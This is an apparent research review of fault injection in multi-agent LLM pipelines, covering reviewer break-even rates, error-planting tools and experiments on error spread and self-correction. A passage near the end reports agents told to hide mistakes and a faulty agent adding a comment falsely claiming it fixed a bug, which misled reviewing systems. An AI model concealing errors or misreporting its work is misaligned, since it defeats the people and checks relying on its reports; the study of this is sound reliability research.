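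| Upstream error rate | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change in correct records | Break-even harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90 | 48 | +42 | 11.3% |
| 10% | 45 | 54 | −9 | 5.0% |
| 5% | 23 | 57 | −34 | 2.4% |
| 2% | 9 | 59 | −50 | 0.9% |

Better upstream agents can therefore make a useful reviewer harmful, even if the reviewer itself doesn't change. If the remaining errors were also harder to repair and the repair rate fell to 30%, the break-even point would rise to 16.7%. A team that upgrades an upstream model should retest its reviewer, and may find it best to remove the reviewer.

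Another option is to review only doubtful records. Suppose a quick check picks out 200 of the 1,000 records, including 60 of the 100 wrong ones. The reviewer would repair 27 records and spoil about 8, a net gain of 19. This works only if the check is reasonably good at finding doubtful records and the reviewer's rates of repairing and spoiling records are the same on them as on the rest.

The calculation also assumes that all errors cost the same. If each error the reviewer repairs would have cost five times as much as each one it introduces, the break-even point falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 5 × 0.45), or 2.6%. A supplier worried about a few very expensive misreadings may therefore reasonably keep a reviewer that increases the total number of mistakes.

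### Which errors to plant

The **kind of error** matters most, because some errors come with a warning and others don't. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, 20.7% of failures gave no immediate signal, compared with 76.2% when part of a message was missing. *AgentCheck* (2026), which alters what an agent's tools return, found a similar difference across five agent set-ups, one of which used GPT-4.1 mini. On average, the set-ups passed 86% to 100% of tests when a tool visibly failed, depending on the fault, but only 42% to 52% when it returned bad data. A test that consists of timeouts and crashes would greatly overstate a pipeline's chance of catching an error that comes without a warning, such as "kg".

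Measured recovery also depends on the **stage** where the error is planted. Using Qwen3-14B, Bu and colleagues planted the same error at each of their four stages separately. The pipeline solved 25, 24, 39 and 2 of the 120 problems with the error at stages one to four, respectively, compared with 68 when nothing was planted. The error did the most damage at the last stage, where no later agent could repair it, but the damage didn't steadily rise or fall across the first three. A repair rate measured at one stage therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate at another.

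**Severity** can mean the size of an error, how often faults occur, or how long they last. A quantity that is 2% too high is harder to notice than one that is more than twice the correct value. Gupta varies the frequency of faults from about 5% to 30% of tool calls. Duration ranges from a brief network problem to a tool that gives the same wrong answer every time.

**Naturally occurring errors** are the hardest to include in a test. A planted error may be easier to catch than a real one because it doesn't fit the surrounding text and isn't one the reviewer would be prone to make itself. Copying the mix of faults found in practice can make a test more realistic. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) does this for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, using incidents from 1,774 code repositories, but warns that public reports give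 a biased picture of which faults occur.

A team can also collect errors from its own clean runs by checking the intermediate outputs, saving the wrong ones and feeding them to the later stages again. This takes a lot of work, since the team has to check about 2,000 outputs to find 100 errors if a stage errs 5% of the time. But the checking also measures the upstream error rate, which the break-even formula requires.

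### Noise and sample size

Two runs of the same pipeline can differ even when nothing has changed. Bu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. When they repeated their experiments, up to 4 of the 120 answers in a given condition still changed between right and wrong. In tests that He and colleagues repeated with the same agent and the same planted false fact, the repeats differed in 11 of 89 cases in whether the agent saw the contrary evidence before using the false fact, afterwards or not at all.

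Running time also varies between runs. When Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one model call by a second in ChatDev, a group of agents that write software together, runs took 48 seconds longer on average, although the median increase was only 14 seconds. They attribute the slowdown to effects on later steps, but some of it could be ordinary variation. Repeating the runs without a planted fault shows how large a difference to expect from that variation alone.

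Repeated runs can also distinguish a pipeline that repairs the same half of the errors every time from one that has an even chance of repairing each error. Both have a repair rate of 50%, but only the second could benefit from another attempt. Gupta reports pass^k, the share of tasks that succeed in all k runs. With two runs, the first pipeline would score 50% and the second about 25%.

The harm rate needs the largest sample because it is small and applies to most of the work. With 12 spoiled records out of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the supplier's harm rate runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. Even if the repair rate were exactly 45%, the break-even point could be anywhere from 7% to 18%, so the team couldn't tell from this test whether the reviewer helps when 10% of records are wrong. With 2,000 correct records and the same harm rate, the break-even range would narrow to about 10% to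 14%. A team that tests mostly planted errors and few clean tasks will learn little about whether to keep the reviewer.

Comparisons between systems are just as easy to overinterpret. Gupta's two types of agent recovered from 81% of 47 faults and 67% of 52 faults, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Bu and colleagues tested whether a remedy helped more with a planted error than without one, but with 120 problems they could reliably detect only effects of about 15 to 18 percentage points or more. Using the same tasks in every condition helps, because researchers can then focus on the tasks whose results changed.

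### Tools for planting errors and recording traces

Several research groups have released tools for this kind of test, which differ mainly in where they introduce faults. Llmmas-otel can change messages between agents, calls to tools and calls to the model. ReliabilityBench introduces faults between an agent and its tools. AgentChaos, which Tan, Sun and colleagues describe in a 2026 paper, intercepts responses from the model's provider, so developers don't have to change their agents' code. It offers 65 ready-made fault settings, and a fault can occur once, on every call, at random or in a burst.

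*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a method of finding software bugs by running a program on many altered inputs. The tool changes the user's request, the agents' descriptions or the order in which the agents start, and then two AI agents search the logs for failures. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to plant. But FLARE doesn't insert a known error with a known correct value, so its results can't provide a repair rate.

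| Tool | What it can insert or change | What it records or checks |
|---|---|---|
| llmmas-otel, by Seyedghorban and colleagues | Delayed, dropped or shortened messages; missing tools; timeouts; rate limits; network errors; malformed outputs | Every agent step, message, tool call and model call, with full messages as an option |
| ReliabilityBench, by Gupta | Timeouts, lost connections, rate limits, partial or empty responses, outdated data, changed data formats | Whether the task reached the right end state |
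| AgentChaos | Server errors, timeouts, empty, shortened or garbled responses, wrong formats, outdated values in tool calls | The full input and output of every model call, with its time and token use |
| SSCBench, by He and colleagues | False dates, payment types and product options; false reports of success | When the agent saw contrary evidence and when it used the false fact |
| FLARE, by Hui and colleagues | Altered requests, agent descriptions and starting order | Logs, which AI agents judge |

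By default, llmmas-otel stores a short preview of each message and a digital fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. A team can use the fingerprint to tell that a handoff differs from the clean run, but it needs to record the full messages to tell whether the difference is a repair. Seyedghorban and colleagues have validated the tool only with delays, which test its timing but not its ability to follow a false value through a pipeline.

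Most of the faults in the table make something late, missing or unreadable. SSCBench comes closest to the misread unit because it replaces one plausible value with another, but it does so in the data a tool returns to a single agent. To test its own pipeline, the supplier would have to write a small rule that changes "lb" to "kg" in the first handoff. Llmmas-otel lets developers add such rules without changing the pipeline's code.

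## Experiments that plant an error and follow it

Several research groups have planted errors in whole systems of agents to find out which arrangements recover best, but their rankings disagree. Hierarchical systems lost the least performance in one experiment and did slightly worse than a simple chain in another. Whether a system is labeled a hierarchy or a chain matters less than whether an agent can still reach correct information after the error.

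### One faulty agent in six systems

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested two systems for each of three structures. In linear systems, messages travel one way, as in a pipeline. MetaGPT has five agents that play roles in a software company, and Self-collaboration has an analyst, a coder and a tester. In flat systems, the agents talk to each other as equals. Camel pairs an agent that does the work with one that keeps asking for improvements, and in SPP a single model plays two to five characters. Hierarchical systems add an agent that oversees the discussion. In MAD, a judge listens to two debaters, and AgentVerse recruits a team of four.

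The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate and 80 judgements about which of two chatbot answers was better. All agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so the results may not hold for current models.

The experimenters made one agent faulty at a time, using one of two methods. In the first, a language model read the agent's instructions, listed mistakes that the other agents would be unlikely to notice, and rewrote the instructions so that the agent would make them. The second left the agent unchanged but replaced a set share of the lines in its messages (20% by default) with wrong ones. Only the second method gives exact control over the number of errors. With the first, some GPT-3.5 agents also gradually lost track of their instructions to make mistakes.

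Average scores fell by 5.5 points in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 in the flat ones and 23.7 in the linear ones. (The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, and doesn't explain the difference.) These results can't show that structure caused the gap, because there were only two systems per structure and the six also differed in their instructions, their number of agents, the job of the faulty agent and their mix of tasks. Self-collaboration and SPP ran only on programming, where a faulty agent lowered scores the most, by 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging answers and 4.7 for translation. Both hierarchical systems ran on all four tasks.

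Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to the top agent seeing several versions of the answer from agents doing the same job. Their explanation supports producing several versions, and a hierarchy that passes only one report to the top would not get this benefit.

The paper uses its terms for error types inconsistently. It defines syntactic errors as violations of "logical or factual correctness", which is closer to what people usually mean by semantic errors. But its discussion of the results uses the usual meanings, where a syntactic error breaks the rules of the programming language and a semantic error is something like a loop that starts at 1 when it should start at 0. On that reading, most systems coped better with syntactic errors. Self-collaboration was hardly affected by them because it uses a compiler, which rejects code with syntactic errors but accepts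 a loop that starts in the wrong place, just as a schema accepts "kg".

Obvious errors sometimes helped. When the share of wrong lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, three systems did better, because other agents noticed the problem and asked for a correction. In one programming task, the planted error was next to the agent's own mistake. Its partner pointed out only the planted error, but the rewrite fixed both.

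Huang and colleagues then added two repair measures to Self-collaboration and Camel. The "challenger" is an extra instruction that tells each agent to question what it receives. The "inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects errors it finds. Self-collaboration normally solved 76.2% of the programming problems. Rewriting the coder's instructions cut this to 43.3%, and adding both repair measures raised it to 75.0%. The paper's headline claim that the measures recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance comes from these figures. When the experimenters altered messages instead, the measures recovered about 93%. Under rewritten instructions, the measures raised Self-collaboration's matched retention from 0.57 to 0.98. The gap between Bu and colleagues' blind and grounded reviewers suggests that an inspector's success also depends on what it can see.

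### A loop that depends on its judge

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, used newer models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and a wider catalogue of 15 faults.

| Where the fault arises | What the experimenters planted |
|---|---|
| Planning | A plan that can't work; a plan with an essential detail missing |
| Memory | Deleted conversation history; a context cut too short |
| Reasoning | Invented facts |
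| Use of tools | The wrong tool; wrong values; a wrong format |
| Agents' own instructions | Blurred roles; an order to trust another agent blindly |
| User's instructions | Contradictory demands; vague wording |
| Communication | Messages returned to the sender, sent many times, or sent to agents they don't concern |

They tested MetaGPT on the same 164 programming problems, Camel on 251 shopping tasks on a simulated website, and Table-Critic on 400 questions about tables. Table-Critic is a closed loop, in which a judge checks each answer and sends faulty ones back for criticism and revision. The score for each fault is a form of matched retention, the share of the tasks a system solved without the fault that it still solves with it.

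Table-Critic's closed loop did much better than MetaGPT's linear workflow on several faults. After an unworkable plan, Table-Critic kept more than 89% of its solved tasks with either model, while MetaGPT kept 44% with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5. With blurred roles, Table-Critic kept 79–91% and MetaGPT 24–32%. According to the paper's abstract, closed loops neutralise over 40% of the faults that make linear workflows collapse. That figure seems to come from the gap of about 45 points for unworkable plans, which is a difference in tasks kept, not a share of the 15 faults. Each system also ran on its own kind of task, so the loop may not explain the whole difference. A bad plan may do less harm to answering a question about a table than to writing a program.

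The loop failed when the judge was faulty. The experimenters told the judge to accept every answer, then planted errors in the answers. Table-Critic still solved 6.3% of the tasks it had solved in clean runs when it used GPT-5, and 70.6% when it used DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and checked the answers anyway. GPT-5 was more accurate in clean runs (87.0% against 78.3%), so in this test the more accurate model left the system far less able to repair errors. Under the same fault, MetaGPT and Camel solved none of the tasks they had solved in clean runs.

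Contradictory or vague requests from the user were almost as damaging. MetaGPT still solved at most 13.7% of the tasks it had solved without these faults, and Table-Critic between 17% and 41%. But agents can't be expected to repair every fault of this kind. If "sort by revenue descending" becomes "organize the data appropriately", only the user knows the original request. Some agents recognised that a request was unclear but had no way to ask the user about it, which partly explains the low scores.

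At the other extreme, ordinary code handled nearly all the communication faults. MetaGPT discards duplicate and misdirected messages, and it still solved more than 93% of the tasks it had solved without the faults. Faulty tool calls were also easy to repair, because the tool returned an error and the agent tried again. Whenever a system's retry or similar mechanism responded to such a fault, it fixed the call. But in the worst combination of system and fault, only a little over 61% of those tasks succeeded, so fixing the call evidently didn't always undo what the fault had already done to the rest of the run.

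### Another path to the evidence

Zhou and colleagues planted faults in 100 tasks, including website administration, software repair and office work, so that messages were lost, late, outdated, incomplete or corrupted. They used three recent models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. Of 15,882 runs where the fault took effect, 80.2% failed. An arrangement they call flat completed 53.0% of its tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3% for a sequential one and 3.2% for a hierarchical one.

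Huang and colleagues use the same names for different arrangements, so this result only appears to reverse their ranking. Zhou and colleagues' flat arrangement is a chain with an added direct link from the agent that gathers the evidence to the agent that makes the final decision. Their hierarchical arrangement has a supervisor with a single worker, so the supervisor, unlike the judge of a debate, has no second version to compare.

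The direct line's advantage comes partly from the experiment's design, because the line carries a copy of the evidence made before the fault occurs. When the last handoff of evidence went missing, the direct line raised the success rate by 66.5 points over the plain chain. When the fault came earlier, before the two lines divided, the difference was less than 0.7 points. The low figures for the other arrangements may count some correct answers as failures, because some tasks also required the expected evidence to have arrived. In one failed run that Zhou and colleagues describe, the answer was right but three required fields of evidence were missing.

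An agent can also recover by looking again. In the administration tasks, the worker consults the website repeatedly. In 110 runs on DeepSeek without the direct line, one of the website's responses never reached the workflow. The worker later received another table from the site in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. In the 110 matching runs, the missing message was instead the worker's report to the next agent, sent after the worker had finished browsing. No agent consulted the website again, and all 110 runs failed.

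Zhou and colleagues built this second look into a safeguard that checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again from the source if it isn't. In a small test of the sequential arrangement with a corrupted handoff, none of 18 runs succeeded without the safeguard and all 18 succeeded with it. When the same fault also corrupted the newly fetched evidence, no runs succeeded. Resending the corrupted message didn't help either. In clean runs, the safeguard never fetched the evidence again, so it made about 15% fewer web requests than a system that always fetches the evidence a second time.

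Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found a similar pattern with wrong facts. They tested six arrangements of agents, using three Qwen models with 9 to 122 billion parameters, on questions that require facts from several documents. A falsehood planted in one agent's input reduced accuracy by about 2 to 4 points on average. The same kind of falsehood in the agents' shared input reduced it by 16 to 27 points.

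The table sets these results side by side. Each row uses its own measure, so only the comparison within a row is meaningful.

| Experiment | Correct information still available | Little or none available |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: one faulty agent | A top agent compares several answers: −5.5 points | One-way chain: −23.7 points |
| Jia and colleagues: essential detail missing | Agents share all messages: over 90% of solved tasks kept | Two agents pass messages back and forth: about 67% kept |
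| Yu and colleagues: false fact | One agent misinformed: −2 to −4 points | All agents with shared input misinformed: −16 to −27 points |
| Zhou and colleagues: final evidence lost (administration tasks) | Direct second line: 94–100% success | Single line: 0% success |

In the earlier supplier example, this is a reason to give the pricing agent the contract along with the extracted record. But a second source helps only if the agent notices the conflict. Zhou and colleagues' direct line cut total failures from about 95% to 32% of the runs that had full detection records. Failures without any immediate warning fell only from 17.6% to 16.6%, and nearly all the remaining ones came from incomplete or corrupted content.

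In the same experiment, repair seemed to help more than better agents did. Switching to another model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the arrangement with the direct line rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. But the experimenters put the faults in the messages rather than in the agents' reasoning, which left better models little to improve, since even an excellent model can't read a message that never arrives.

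### How an error changes on the way

A wrong number may also become harder to recognise as agents work with it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar followed 346 wrong numbers through a pipeline that writes financial reports. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency. Singh and Pawar changed the figures straight after extraction, shifting amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

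They describe four states that an error passes through: a raw fact, a derived figure, a narrative and an approved conclusion. In their example, the researcher reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses that figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain trouble, and the reviewer, who has no access to the filings, approves the well-argued text.

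GPT-4o, also without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the wrong numbers after the first stage but only 50.9% in the final report. At the first stage, other models flagged between 51.4% (the older Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B). All of them had to judge by plausibility, and they missed more of the altered dollar amounts than of the altered percentages. A dollar amount that is 13% too high looks ordinary for a company of Boeing's size.

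In a second pipeline, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Singh and Pawar placed a gate after each of the first three agents. Each gate was a program that compared the numbers with reference values and passed corrections to the next agent. The first gate caught 75.4% of the planted errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Singh and Pawar therefore estimate the chances that an error escapes at each handoff as 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying these chances gives a predicted 10.6% of errors reaching the end, but the measured share was 16.2%. They advise developers to put the first gate directly after the first agent and to leave out the third if resources are short.

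These escape rates rise steeply partly because each percentage is calculated from all 346 errors, including those that had already gone. Only 70.2% were still present after the second stage and 24.6% after the third. Of the errors still present at each gate, the three gates caught about 78%, 74% and 43%. The third gate is still the weakest, but it is much better than 10.7% suggests.

The gates also do not work independently, although the multiplication assumes they do. All three together caught 76.9% of the errors, only 1.5 points more than the first alone. The second gate therefore mostly caught errors that the first had already flagged but the analyst had left in place. In about a third of the cases where a gate caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong number without putting in the right one. These results support the advice to start with an early gate, and suggest that a second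 gate is useful for checking whether the next agent has made the correction.

The finding mentioned earlier, that a single check at the end hardly reduced the number of surviving errors, is weaker evidence for early gates because that check could only flag errors, and no agent came after it to correct them. In the first pipeline, a program that had the right numbers still detected 67.1% of the planted errors in the final text. An end reviewer that had the filings and could send a report back might therefore remove many of them, though unlike the program, it would not have a copy of the researcher's output from before the experimenters changed it.

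### Predicting how far an error spreads

Testing every stage of every arrangement takes many runs, so Yu and colleagues tried to predict how an error spreads from measurements on individual agents. They ran each task with and without a planted error, and a scoring model rated from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input differed between the two runs and how much its output differed. An agent's response is how the difference in its output relates to the difference in its input.

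In a simple chain with one kind of error, the responses multiply. Suppose that three agents pass on 80%, 50% and 90% of a difference in their input. The final output then differs by

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36

or 36% of the original difference. If the second agent consulted the contract and passed on only 10%, the result would be about 7%. When an error can reach the end by several routes, the model adds up their contributions.

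The full version tracks four kinds of error at once: false facts, inventions, departures from the sources and irrelevance. Each response is therefore a matrix, since one kind of error in the input can produce another in the output. For every agent, Yu and colleagues estimate two relations:

input difference = A × (planted difference and differences in upstream outputs)

output difference = M × input difference

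A describes how an agent's input is put together, and M how the agent transforms it.

The predictions ranked the test conditions well by how strongly the systems responded. Their rank correlation with the measured responses, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.84 across the three models, compared with 0.47 for a formula that linked the planted error directly to the final output without accounting for the agents in between. The predictions of response size were only slightly more accurate than the direct formula's, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. The method may help a team decide which arrangement to test first, but it doesn't replace the test. It also measures how much an output changed, not whether the answer was wrong. The scoring model behind these predictions received information about the intended error and was told not to treat it as evidence, so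 its ratings were not fully blind.

Yu and colleagues also used the method to choose which agent to repair. They disabled selected agents by telling them to return only a placeholder, then restored one agent's original instructions. When the method chose which agent to restore, accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.31, almost the 0.32 of the intact system. This shows that the method can locate an agent that has stopped working, provided a healthy run is available for comparison. The test did not cover the harder problem of finding an agent that still works but makes mistakes.

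In another test, one agent selected by the method received retrieved documents. Accuracy was an average of 19 points higher than in the same system without retrieval, and the system used 16% more tokens (the units of text that models process). The inputs contained no planted errors, so the gain shows the value of extra evidence in ordinary work, not recovery from a fault.

### What planted errors leave out

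Planting an error sets the error rate of one stage to 100%, or close to it. The experiment can measure repair, but it can't show whether repair is worth more than prevention, because that depends on how often the stage errs without interference. In Self-collaboration, the challenger and inspector together raised the share of problems solved from 43.3% to 75.0% when the coder was sabotaged, but only from 76.2% to 76.8%, or one more problem out of 164, with an ordinary coder.

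The same figures suggest that planted errors are easier to repair than the ones agents make themselves. The two measures recovered 52 of the 54 problems lost to sabotage, but made a net gain of only one among the 39 that the system failed on its own. The comparison isn't quite fair, because sabotage mostly affected problems within the system's abilities, while some of the 39 may have been too hard for the model however often it checked. But planted errors are generally easier to repair, because an agent whose correct message has been altered can usually write it correctly again when another agent objects, while one that has misunderstood the contract will probably misread it a second time.

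For some purposes, planted errors can still stand in for real ones. Labelling real failures by hand is expensive and labelled data are scarce, so *Aegis* supplies 9,533 runs labelled with the faulty agent and the type of error. A collection like this can help developers train or test a tool that finds the responsible agent, but it doesn't show how common each error is in their own pipeline.

These experiments also lack an agent that defends or hides the planted error. The closest case to concealment is in Huang and colleagues' programming tasks. The other agents found a bug when the code had no comments, but they approved the code when the faulty agent left the bug in place and added a comment claiming to have fixed it. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six systems.

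Better models may be better at this kind of deception. With GPT-3.5, rewriting an agent's instructions and altering its messages lowered performance by similar amounts, 11.4 and 12.1 points. With GPT-4o, altered messages lowered it by 11.3 points, but an agent instructed to make mistakes unnoticed lowered it by 18.2. Because these agents were following instructions, the experiments do not show how often an agent would hide a mistake without being told to, or whether it would do so where reviewers look least. If the chemicals supplier plants "kg" in the first handoff, it learns whether the pricing agent rereads the contract. It would need a different test to learn whether the pricing agent still does so when the first agent says it has already checked the unit.

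## What reviewing agents repair and what they spoil

The simplest way to review a model's work is to ask the same model to look at it again, but early tests of this went badly. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had four models answer questions, criticise their own answers and answer again, without any outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Llama 2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5% over the two rounds. After two rounds, every model scored lower on every test than it had with its first answers.

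Earlier studies had reported gains, but some used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The harm rate under this rule is always zero, because the model never revises an answer that is already right. Without this rule, GPT-3.5 spoiled more right answers than it repaired wrong ones. In another study, the request for a revision contained instructions that the original request had left out. When Huang, Chen and colleagues wrote a better original request, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

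Those models are now several generations old. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer ones and found that the result depends heavily on the task. The paper reports how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The table converts a selection of these counts into repair rates, the share of initially wrong answers that became right, and harm rates, the share of initially right answers that became wrong.

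| Task | Model | Accuracy before and after | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Logic formulas | Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Reasoning puzzles, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Reasoning puzzles, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0% → 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
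| Expert questions, multiple choice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

In the logic task, a model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Finding them is hard, but the model can easily check them by putting them into the formula. All five models in the study improved on this task and spoiled few right answers. Revision also helped more on the types of reasoning puzzle that two AI judges had rated as easier to verify (the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain).

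On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77% of its right answers but still scored slightly higher, because 89% of its first answers had been wrong. The rise is small enough to be chance, and the second answer may have been little more than another guess. In a pipeline that is usually right, a reviewer with these rates would replace most of the right answers with wrong ones.

So the 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule. The strongest models gained less from revision, though, and Stav and colleagues suggest this may be because they already revise their work while they reason. The comparison also gives the revising model extra computation, whereas Huang, Chen and colleagues had insisted on comparing methods with equal computation. Stav and colleagues did not test whether several independent attempts would have done as well as a revision.

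### Reviewing someone else's mistake

A pipeline usually gives the review to another agent, which receives the work as input. This changes how models respond to errors, even when both agents run on the same model. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical mistakes in two places. In one condition the model's own answer stated that 1 + 1 is 3, and in the other the user's message did. The "blind spot" is then

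1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's own answer)/(accuracy with the mistake in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 would mean that a model did equally well whether or not the mistake appeared to be its own. The average across 14 open-weight models without extended reasoning was 64.5%, so they reached the right answer about a third as often when the mistake appeared to be their own. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

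The models had the knowledge to correct these mistakes, since adding the word "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In most of the ordinary training sets he examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a change of mind. In two large sets generated by reasoning models, typical examples contained 30 and 170 such words. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, were more optimistic, finding that a range of open-weight models, including some without training in long reasoning, corrected mistakes planted in their reasoning. The two results are compatible, since a model can correct many of its own mistakes and still correct more of the user's.

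This seems to favour a separate reviewer, even one that runs on the same model. But when Tsui collected mistakes that models had made on their own and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest. A second copy of the same model may therefore do well in a test with planted errors but catch very few of the errors the first copy makes on its own.

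### Showing later agents the original problem

If rereading the work is not enough, the reviewer needs better evidence. Bu and colleagues tested how much an agent recovers when it can rebuild what it needs from the original problem, a property they call re-derivability. Their pipeline solved arithmetic word problems in four stages: extracting the figures, setting up the calculation, computing the result and formatting the answer. In the strict version, every stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output.

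The researchers planted a wrong value in the first stage's output, then showed the original problem again to none, one, two or all three of the later stages, starting with the second stage. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 120.

| Model | Strict pipeline, no error | Error, problem shown to no later stage | Shown to 1 | Shown to 2 | Shown to 3 | No error, shown to 3 | One direct call |
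|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 68 | 25 | 64 | 72 | 72 | 104 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83 | 24 | 67 | 69 | 69 | 97 | 98 |
| Phi-4 | 100 | 23 | 64 | 69 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 16 | 31 | 40 | 44 | 46 | 62 |

Showing the problem to all three later stages raised accuracy with the planted error by 23 to 39 percentage points. For some models, part of this gain was a general improvement. Qwen3-14B solved 47 more problems with the error, but also 36 more without it, because the strict pipeline had been losing information even without the error. Phi-4 gives the clearest evidence of repair, since it solved 47 more problems with the error and one fewer without it.

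A longer prompt could in principle have helped by itself, so Bu and colleagues also showed the later stages versions of the problem with some of the words replaced by blanks. This kept the prompts at nearly the same length. On Qwen3-14B, the number of problems solved despite the error rose with the share of words left visible:

| Words visible | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
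| Problems solved | 23 | 28 | 45 | 58 | 72 |

The other three models followed the same pattern. On Phi-4, the pipeline solved 70 problems with the readable prompt and 22 with the fully blanked one. The blanked prompt was slightly longer, so the drop evidently came from losing the words rather than from shortening the prompt.

Most of the benefit came from showing the problem to the stage directly after the error. Once that stage had rebuilt the right figures, later stages received correct input and had little left to repair. It accounted for 83%, 96% and 87% of the total gain on Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, but only about half on Llama, so the pattern is less general than the paper suggests. On Qwen3-14B, showing the problem to one stage added only about 60 tokens to the 918 that the pipeline used per problem. Once the chemicals supplier's pricing agent has the contract, the supplier would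 gain less by also giving it to the agent that writes the offer.

Many agent frameworks already pass on more than the previous stage's output, so Bu and colleagues also gave every stage the full history of earlier messages. Without a planted error, this raised the number of problems Qwen3-14B solved from 68 to 94. With the error, it barely helped, because the history began with the corrupted message and did not include the original problem. The four models solved about 26, 21, 21 and 8 problems in this condition. When the later stages also received the original problem, the models solved 72, 70, 66 and 35.

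The agents often followed the wrong message even when they could see the original problem. Phi-4 still solved 29 fewer problems with the error than without it when all three later stages had the problem. When Bu and colleagues replaced the wrong message with meaningless text of the same length, Phi-4 solved 99 problems, as many as it did without an error. The same replacement reduced Qwen3-14B's total from 72 problems to 49, presumably because the corrupted message still contained some useful work. The instructions may have encouraged agents to trust the message, since they stated that the agent did not have the original problem even when the prompt included it.

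The last column of the table weakens the case for the pipeline as a whole. Even without a planted error, the strict pipeline solved 32 and 15 fewer problems than one direct call on the two Qwen models, and 38 fewer on Llama. On Phi-4 it solved seven more, which could be chance. A shorter, three-stage pipeline did about as well as one call on all four models. Bu and colleagues conclude that one call is better for such tasks unless a team needs stages for another reason, such as tools or budgets that one call can't handle.

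Access to the original problem doesn't always let later agents repair an error. Bu and colleagues ran the same test on six other kinds of task, including one in which agents follow directions across a grid. Without an error, the two Qwen models and Phi-4 each solved at least 112 of 120 grid problems. With the error, and the problem shown to all three later stages, they solved 27, 10 and 7. On logic puzzles, by contrast, Phi-4's score recovered from 36 to 111 out of 120.

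All four models are small (8 to 14 billion parameters) and ran with extended reasoning off. If Tsui is right about the effect of training on reasoning, current reasoning models may handle such errors better. The main experiment used one kind of error, always in the first stage. Bu and colleagues wrote their statistical plan after seeing the accuracy results, and it covers only the effect of showing the problem and the test with blanked words. They label everything else exploratory.

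### Reviewers that can and cannot see the problem

The inspector that Huang, Zhou and colleagues added to their coding systems received the message history, so their results cannot show how much this access helped. Bu and colleagues compared a blind inspector with a grounded one on the same 120 problems. The table again gives the number solved. The figures without a reviewer differ slightly from those above because they come from separate runs.

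| Model | Error, no reviewer | Error, blind | Error, grounded | No error, no reviewer | No error, blind | No error, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 25 | 98 | 68 | 68 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 24 | 93 | 80 | 83 | 95 |
| Phi-4 | 22 | 21 | 94 | 99 | 76 | 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 7 | 50 | 24 | 8 | 52 |

With the planted error, the grounded inspector solved 43 to 73 more problems than the blind one. On both Qwen models, the blind inspector did not change the result on any problem. It received a calculation containing a wrong number and had nothing to compare the number with.

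When there was no planted error, adding the blind inspector made Phi-4 lose a net 23 of the 99 problems it had been solving, and Llama lost 16 of 24. A team that added such a reviewer as a precaution would have made a working pipeline worse. Qwen3-8B gained three problems, which could be chance.

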